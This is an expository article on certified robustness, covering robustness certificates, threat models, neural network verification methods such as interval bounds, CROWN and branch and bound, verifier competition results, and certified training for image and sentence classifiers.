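# Certified robustness: provable limits on what an adversary can do to a learned system

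## What a robustness certificate says

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers prove limits on the damage an adversary can do to a learned system. The adversary might alter a photograph before it reaches an image classifier, add doctored examples to a model's training data, or insert a false passage into the documents a language model draws on. A robustness certificate is a proof that tampering within a stated limit cannot change the system's output, or cannot change it by more than a stated amount. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from image classification, where the problem first drew wide attention.

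### Why testing was not enough

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, dates the first ones against simple spam filters to 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a deep network misclassify images with changes that a person could hardly see. They searched for the changes that most increased the network's error, and the same changes could make a second network misclassify images even though it was trained on a different part of the data.

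Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because models add up many weighted inputs, so many tiny shifts that all push the same way produce a large shift in the total. Their simplest demonstration used logistic regression, which bases its decision on a single weighted sum of the pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. Its error rate rose to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the model most toward the wrong answer.

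One obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. In one experiment, it reduced the share of adversarial examples that a type of network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the second figure is for a quick, single-step attack, and a patient attacker would take more steps.

Many later defences failed in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the slope information that an attack program follows towards an error. The damaging inputs still existed, but the program could no longer find them. Some of these defences passed each image through a cleaning step that has no usable slope. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the researchers computed the slope as if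 the step did nothing, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the rules its designers had set. A form of adversarial training held up better and still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack.

NIST's history also includes a pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another group that circumvented thirteen defences. Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind these failures: an attacker needs only one change that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Showing that requires a proof, no matter how many attacks have failed.

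### The definition

Let f be the system, x an input, and S(x) the set of inputs the adversary may substitute for x. A certificate for f at x is a proof that some stated property of f(x′) holds for every x′ in S(x). For a classifier, the property is usually that f(x′) equals f(x), so the label doesn't change. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write this as a yes-or-no rule, where a yes at x implies that the label is constant throughout S(x).

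A certificate must hold for every input in the set S(x), which can be very large. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the adversary can change each number by at most 8, S(x) can contain 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can test that many images one at a time, so a certificate has to rest on an argument about the entire set.

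The threat model is the choice of S(x). It limits what the adversary may change but, for most certificates, not what the adversary knows. An adversary with a full copy of the model has no better chance than one who knows nothing about it, because the proof covers every change either could make. Methods that draw random noise when they answer are an exception, and for these Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the model but cannot predict the noise drawn for each answer.

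A certificate can hold for a wrong label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that when a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong label to nearby inputs. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the time of use, which is what the model is used to predict.

### Measuring the adversary's budget

For images, S(x) is usually a ball, the set of all inputs within some distance ε of x. The L2 size of a change is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single number. Less often, researchers use the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. For an input of two numbers, the L2 ball is a circle, the L∞ ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond, as *SoK* illustrates (Li, Xie and Li,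 2020).

Budgets in different measures cannot be compared directly. Athalye and colleagues tested several defences at an L∞ size of 0.031, which is about 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. If an adversary changes all 3,072 numbers of a small photograph by that amount, the L2 size of the change is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.7. An L2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 would not cover that change.

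Many threat models involve no distance of this kind. NIST describes attackers who insert or modify training samples. For these attacks, the system f has to include the whole procedure, from training on the data to answering a query, and S contains every training set that differs from the original in at most k examples. The altered examples can contain anything, because S limits only their number. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from passages fetched from a document collection, S can contain every list of passages that results from inserting at most k′ malicious ones.

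Sets like these may also be asymmetric, meaning that the adversary can turn x into x′ but not x′ into x. This matters because a deployed system receives the text after the adversary has altered it, so the certificate must cover the clean original. If the adversary may insert up to three words, the defender must check every text that can be made by deleting up to three words from the altered one. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set of texts the inverse ball. For L2 and L∞, the inverse ball is the same as the ordinary one, because if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′.

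### A certificate worked by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b to get a score, and assigns a label by the score's sign. With weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 1) has a score of 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so its label is "positive". To change that label, an adversary must move x far enough to bring the score down to zero or below.

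A change δ to the input x alters the score by w·δ. Among changes with an L2 length of at most ε, the most damaging one points directly against w and lowers the score by ε times the L2 length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The score is therefore at least 8 − 5ε, so it stays positive for every change with an L2 length below 8/5 = 1.6. This bound cannot be improved, because the change (−0.96, −1.28) has an L2 length of exactly 1.6 and moves x to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 0.

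If the adversary can instead change each number by at most ε, an L∞ budget, the worst choice lowers both numbers by ε, and the score falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The L∞ radius is therefore 8/7, or about 1.14. If an L1 budget limits the total change to ε, the worst choice lowers only the number with the larger weight. The score then falls by 4ε, and the radius is 2.

All three are cases of one formula, which Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence* for a linear classifier with a constant term. The certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that an input change of size one can shift the score. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and score. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against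 Adversarial Manipulation*, divide the gap between the winning score and a rival's by the dual norm of the difference in their weights, then take the smallest result over all rivals, which is also exact for linear classifiers.

The formula also explains why the logistic regression's error rose from 1.6% to 99%. An L∞ change of 0.25 can shift the score by up to 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. For digit images with 784 pixels, that is 196 times the average absolute weight, and few images are classified by a margin that large. So a model can be easy to certify and still be fragile. Brau and colleagues insist on distinguishing certifiability from robustness, because a network may also resist every attack when nobody has a practical way to prove it.

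### Sound and complete methods

The exact radius is hard to compute for deep networks, so certification methods generally don't compute it. They must still be sound, meaning that they never certify a false property. A method that certifies nothing is sound but useless. A method is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. When a sound and complete method finishes without issuing a certificate, S(x) must contain a damaging input. When an incomplete method fails to certify, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude to prove it safe. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the worst-case running time of every known complete method grows unmanageably with network size.

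A change that looks harmless can easily make a certificate unsound. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) study systems that classify many noisy copies of an input, discard the copies on which the classifier is unsure, and take a vote among the rest. The standard radius formula expects each label's share of all the copies. Using its share of the remaining votes instead can make the radius too large. In one example with a single input number, this gives a radius of 0.19, but the label flips at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives exactly 0.10.

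### Three kinds of accuracy

A certificate applies to one input, but people who compare systems want one figure for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of test cases that a system answers correctly when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a method proves that the answer stays correct under every attack the threat model allows. Attacked accuracy is the share for which the answer stays correct under the particular attacks someone tried.

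Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack program finds allowed changes that make it mislabel 300 of those 900, and a sound method certifies another 450. Clean accuracy is 90%, attacked accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 45%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images that are labeled correctly under every allowed change, lies between 45% and 60%. It is at least 45% because each of the 450 certified images has a proof, and at most 60% because 400 images are either mislabeled from the start or have a known change that causes a mislabeling. The remaining 150 images are undecided. Further work can only narrow the range, by lowering the upper bound with a better attack or raising the lower bound with a better proof.

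In the linear case, certified and attacked accuracy are equal because the worst change is known exactly. The 99% error on 3s and 7s comes from the strongest possible attack at that budget, so both accuracies are 1%. For deep networks, certified accuracy is usually lower than attacked accuracy, partly because the proofs are weak and partly because the attacks are.

Some authors also report how many predictions received a certificate, whether right or wrong, which can make a system look better than it is. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, on the ImageNet photograph collection at an L2 radius of 0.14. It certified 70.06% of the predictions, but the certified accuracy was 56.08%, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

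### How strong the guarantee is

Some certificates hold with certainty for a given input. The linear calculation gives such a certificate because it involves no randomness. If the arithmetic is right, no change smaller than 1.6 flips the label.

Some certificates hold for a single input only with high probability. Methods that rely on random sampling can certify a vulnerable input by chance, so their designers fix a small error rate in advance. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical confidence level, meaning that if an input is vulnerable, the method will decline to certify it with at least that probability. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling, which the adversary can't influence. Across 10,000 vulnerable inputs, there could still be up to ten false certificates on average.

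A marginal guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over a population of inputs, not any particular input. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a check on a set of held-out examples so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs both pass the check and have had their label flipped by an adversary. If that share is 5%, all the failures could still fall on one class of input, and if that class makes up 5% of the traffic, every member of it could fail. The average is also taken over possible held-out sets, so the true rate can exceed 5% with an unlucky set. In return, the certification step needs one run of the network per image, compared with 1,950 for their version of randomized smoothing. Whether that is a good trade depends on who bears the failures, since an average guarantee is acceptable for filtering spam but of little comfort to a patient whose scan is misread.

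### Outside the threat model

A certificate gives no information about changes outside its set S(x). In the two-number example, the change (0, −1.5) has an L2 size of 1.5, so the L2 certificate covers it, but it is outside the L∞ radius of 1.14. The change (−1.14, −1.14) is just inside the L∞ radius, but its L2 size of 1.61 is slightly too large for the L2 certificate. The label stays the same under both changes, but each certificate guarantees this for only one of them.

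Bigger mismatches are common. Zhao observes that hardening a classifier against small input changes does nothing to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within a norm bound. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimization to find tiny changes. Shifting a logo sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values by most of their range, so even a sound certificate for changes of up to 8 brightness steps does not cover it.

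## Proofs that bound a network's computation

For a linear classifier, a single division gives the exact certified radius. A neural network alternates linear steps with nonlinear functions, so we cannot find the worst input in S(x) as directly from its weights. A verifier, a program that searches for certificates, instead works out what values the inputs in S(x) can produce as they pass through the network.

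Most networks in this field use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Starting from the input h₀, layer k computes zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where Wₖ is a matrix of weights and bₖ a list of constants, and then applies the ReLU to each entry to get hₖ = ReLU(zₖ). Each entry belongs to one neuron. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. To certify a label, the verifier must show that the label's score is higher than every other class's score throughout S(x). A positive lower bound on the smallest gap proves this, so the verifier does not need to compute the gap exactly.

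A very small network is enough to compare the main methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Since y equals |x|, its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose the task is to prove that y stays below 1.5.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. If each entry of a layer's input x lies within the corresponding entry of r from a midpoint c, then the values of z = Wx + b lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

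In the example, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 1] and interval arithmetic bounds their sum by [0, 2]. This bound is sound, since it contains the true range, but it doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The bound includes 2 because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent.

The error can grow quickly with depth. The value 2y − 1 again has a true range of [−1, 1], so it can be the input to another copy of the same block. After ten blocks, the true range is still [−1, 1], but the computed interval is [−1, 2047].

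Intervals work better on some other networks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems showing that networks that can be verified with intervals also have the universal approximation property, meaning they can closely imitate other functions. The networks constructed this way are probably exponentially large, so in practice people train networks to suit the method instead.

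### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Suppose the verifier already has limits l ≤ z ≤ u for a neuron's input. If l is at least 0, then ReLU(z) is just z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Such a neuron is stable, and its bounds are exact. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier uses

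αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its bend.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels the x terms and gives an upper bound of 1, which proves the property and is the best possible bound. The lower bound is (α − α′)x, where α and α′ are the slopes chosen for the two neurons. Equal slopes give 0, which is exact, but slopes of 0 and 1 give only −1. The extension α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. With equal slopes, the chain of ten blocks also keeps its exact range of [−1, 1].

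For a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. Suppose the gap between two class scores is at least λ·hₖ + c, where λ is a list of coefficients. The verifier replaces each entry of hₖ by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if it is negative, which keeps the expression a valid lower bound. The result is linear in zₖ and therefore in hₖ₋₁. Repeating the step leads back to the input and a bound of the form a·x′ + c′. For every x′ within ε of x, this is at least

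a·x + c′ − ε‖a‖*,

where ‖a‖* is the same dual norm as in the linear classifier's radius. If the number is positive, the rival cannot win. The limits l and u for the hidden neurons come from the same procedure, which treats each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

### The convex barrier

For an unstable neuron, the line z, the constant 0 and the upper line enclose a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. So no convex bound based only on one neuron and its limits can be tighter than the triangle, and even the triangle can be too loose.

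The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, outputs the larger input, so its output never exceeds 1. The second neuron is stable because x₂ is never negative, so it outputs exactly x₂. The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation's upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point the first neuron's input and true output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.5.

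In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that single-neuron relaxations allow. These bounds closed little of the gap between what earlier relaxations could prove and what attacks could break, so tighter linear bounds on individual neurons would not have helped much.

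A verifier can get past this barrier by bounding several neurons together. In the two-input network, the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 on the two hidden outputs holds everywhere, but it doesn't follow from the two neurons' separate triangles. A verifier that derives such constraints for groups of neurons can bound later layers more tightly. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2025) proved that, for any fixed number of neurons and layers treated jointly, even the tightest convex relaxation gives inexact bounds on some networks. The bounds can become exact if the verifier divides the input set into suitable convex pieces.

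### Branch and bound

In the first example, splitting the input range at 0 gives an exact bound. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so even interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. The other half, [−1, 0], gives the same bound with the neurons swapped. The two halves cover every input, so this bound holds for the whole range.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first tries to prove the property on the whole set. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and tries each part, discarding the parts it proves and splitting the rest again. It stops when no parts are left, which proves the property, or when it finds an input that violates the property. It can split the range of an input, or it can split an unstable neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. In the two-input network, splitting the unstable neuron leaves the output equal to x₁ in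 one branch and x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 1.

A split adds a condition that the verifier should use in its bounds. In the branch where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ − x₂. The minimum of x₁ − x₂ over the whole square of inputs is −1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but that point is outside the branch. β-CROWN includes the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. To bound a quantity g from below where z ≥ 0, it bounds g − βz from below over the whole square. This is valid because subtracting βz never raises the value inside the branch. Here g and z are both x₁ − x₂, so β = 1 gives a bound of 0, which is the true minimum in the branch. The verifier can therefore keep using fast linear bounds after each split. It chooses β by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes.

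The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these parts on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, add that it also uses cutting planes, extra constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks it can use mixed integer programming, which gives each unstable neuron a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

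h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle relaxation.

NeuralSAT, another complete verifier, borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, the verifier records that combination to avoid exploring it again.

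### Why exact verification is hard

A network with N unstable neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of "on" and "off", and it is linear within each. Branch and bound must therefore finish eventually, at least in exact arithmetic, but 300 unstable neurons can have up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A short construction shows why it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes the term ReLU(1 − s), where s = A + (1 − B) + C. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 0 when the clause holds and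 1 when it fails, so the output y₁ = 1 − (the sum of these terms over all clauses) reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

The network must also rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For each input x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these expressions. Then some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, so its size grows in proportion to the formula's. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

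This applies to the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. Reluplex's best-known test was on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

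### What the competitions measured

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets nothing if it gives no answer. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so that large benchmarks do not dominate the total. Teams choose among cloud machines that cost the same.

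*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The regular benchmarks are those that at least half of the participants voted to include. Eight teams entered, and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2 and PyRAT with 1228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. Across both tracks, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

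The July 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Several benchmarks were new or had moved into the regular track, so the slight fall from 95% does not mean that verifiers got worse.

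The 94% figure depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so we can't infer that verifiers can settle 94% of the questions someone might ask about a typical network. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the others. Some designers, however, remove easy cases. The benchmark of photographs in 100 classes leaves out images that plain CROWN could already certify, and α,β-CROWN solved 80% of what remained.

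Two simpler entries roughly show what each part of the method contributes. Agate, an early version of a new tool, combined intervals with input splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. The table gives the number of properties each tool proved in 2026, excluding counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate: intervals, input splitting | SuperSimple: linear bounds, no splitting | α,β-CROWN: linear bounds, splitting |
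|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Handwritten digits under shear | 792 | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

The tools differ in maturity and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the pattern fits the theory. Cutting the input box into small pieces makes up for crude bounds when a network has five inputs, but with 4,000 inputs, halving every range just once would produce 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Linear bounds matter far more with that many inputs, and splitting added only one proof on the malware networks.

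A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. When the set S(x) is small enough, most neurons are stable and need neither approximation nor splitting.

Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. A 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers specially trained to be certifiable. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict in 2,994 of 60,000 cases. Two of the classifiers label small colour photographs that an adversary may alter by up to 2 brightness steps. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the wider one 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one.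 The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, so nobody can yet tell which is more robust.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain operations harder to bound than the ReLU. Their attention step multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

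Products are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLUs are. If p and q both lie in [−1, 1], the tightest linear lower bounds on pq are p + q − 1 and −p − q − 1. At p = q = 0 the product is 0, but both bounds give −1. For a ReLU on the same range, the upper line is never off by more than 0.5, and splitting the range at 0 removes the error. Splitting the ranges of p and q in half only reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25, because a product is curved everywhere.

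Researchers are working on tighter bounds for both operations. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two kinds of adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention. For softmax, Winninger, Urban and Wei start from zonotopes in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (2025). Zonotopes are regions that several verifiers use because they record how neurons vary together, but ordinary ones represent softmax imprecisely. A more expressive kind can describe regions that are not convex. Existing methods for computing bounds from it take exponential time, so Winninger and colleagues use Lagrangian duality, the principle behind β-CROWN's multipliers.

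One VNN-COMP benchmark uses two vision transformers that classify images. They have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the designers replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The adversary may change each pixel value by one brightness step. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in 2026, but this is weak evidence that it is better. The designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to detect on this benchmark, and ACT lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks.

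The sentence classifiers in the competition use a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn sentences into lists of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, computed their lists, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then checks the small network over that box. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording has no guarantee if its list falls outside the box.

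Memory is a major obstacle to verifying a whole language model. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard versions of interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN must hold their matrices on one processor. The smallest version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, represents each token (a word or part of one) by 768 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens has 76,800 numbers at each layer. A full matrix of linear coefficients from one such layer to another has 5.9 billion entries and takes about 24 gigabytes, the entire memory of the graphics card that most VNN-COMP teams used. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt methods for training large models to spread the memory load across several processors, but this does not tighten the bounds, whose errors can still build up from layer to layer.

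For now, researchers can verify parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied simpler networks that people use to interpret GPT-2, each of which imitates one of its layers. They proved limits on how much each imitation can differ from the original layer when an adversary replaces words with synonyms. At layer 1, the typical error for one kind of imitation was provably below 1 in every coordinate. Both the limits and the errors that attacks found grew in later layers, so loose proofs don't fully explain the larger limits.

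Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". At each layer, they took the internal states that some sentences with synonym replacements produced and enclosed them in a convex region. Other synonym replacements could produce states outside that region, and the proof does not cover those replacements. Ideally, they would have carried the set of all synonym replacements from the input through every earlier layer.

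## Networks trained or built to be certifiable

A verifier's success depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one seven-layer architecture in many ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After adversarial training against changes of up to 2 brightness steps (an L∞ budget of 2/255), the network classified 88.67% of clean test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten, so Mao and colleagues put the certified accuracy at about zero. The same architecture reached a certified accuracy of 64.41% when trained with a loss designed for certification.

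Adversarial training makes attacks fail, but it doesn't keep a verifier's bounds tight enough. The main obstacle is unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in S(x) and off for others. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found that a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a recent adversarial method. A network with ordinary training had far more than either.

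### Training on the worst case

Let mᵢ be the true class's score minus the score of class i. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)), where the sum is over the wrong classes. Robust training should minimise the maximum of this loss over S(x), but computing that maximum is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which can be lower than the true maximum.

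Certified training uses a value that can only be too high. The standard method runs interval bound propagation over S(x), obtains a lower bound m̲ᵢ on each gap, and minimises

ℓ_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(−m̲ᵢ)).

If this loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every m̲ᵢ is positive and the training image already has a certificate.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap is 2 on the clean image. An attack lowers the gap to 0.5, and the interval lower bound is −3. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 3.05, so the true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 3.05. Training on the interval-bound loss can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the intervals more accurate.

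Interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent, so its bounds are loose wherever terms from different neurons cancel. Interval training penalises weights that rely on such cancellation, even when those weights would help the network classify clean images.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed this approach in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). To keep training stable, they had to start with a tiny allowed perturbation and increase it over hundreds of passes through the data.

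### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Later methods relax the interval loss to recover some clean accuracy. SABR, from *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023), first runs an attack to find a nearly worst input. It then propagates intervals only through a small box around that input, with a half-width of λε for some λ below 1. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024), averages the two imperfect losses:

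ℓ = (1 − α)ℓ_attack + αℓ_IBP.

In the two-class example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.73.

Both losses can fall below the true worst case, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness. The certificates remain sound because a verifier checks the finished network over all of S(x).

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack term in this average. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a student network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the clean ones. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 10%, the student's target logit gap is log 9, or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became. For the 2/255 budget, the teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy, but none of the ten images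 tried was certified. The student had 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy.

### The accuracy cost on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods in one code base. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several of them in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, using an automatic search for good combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Where Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list two settings, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output.

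| Training method | 2/255, Mao and colleagues | 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255, Mao and colleagues | 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

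Ordinary training gives the same network a clean accuracy of 91.27%. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 79.21% at 2/255, a loss of 12 points, and 53.69% at 8/255, a loss of almost 38 points. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.84%. The loss in clean accuracy can be much smaller on an easier task. For handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.1, MTL-IBP had a clean accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and a certified accuracy of 98.37%.

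At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since the first interval method, which reaches 35.35% when well tuned. AD-CERT's lead of 0.49 points is no larger than the standard deviation of up to 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues found when they retrained their networks from different random starting points. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. In a test on 10,000 handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 that none of six networks could certify. If the failures were independent, there would have been almost none.

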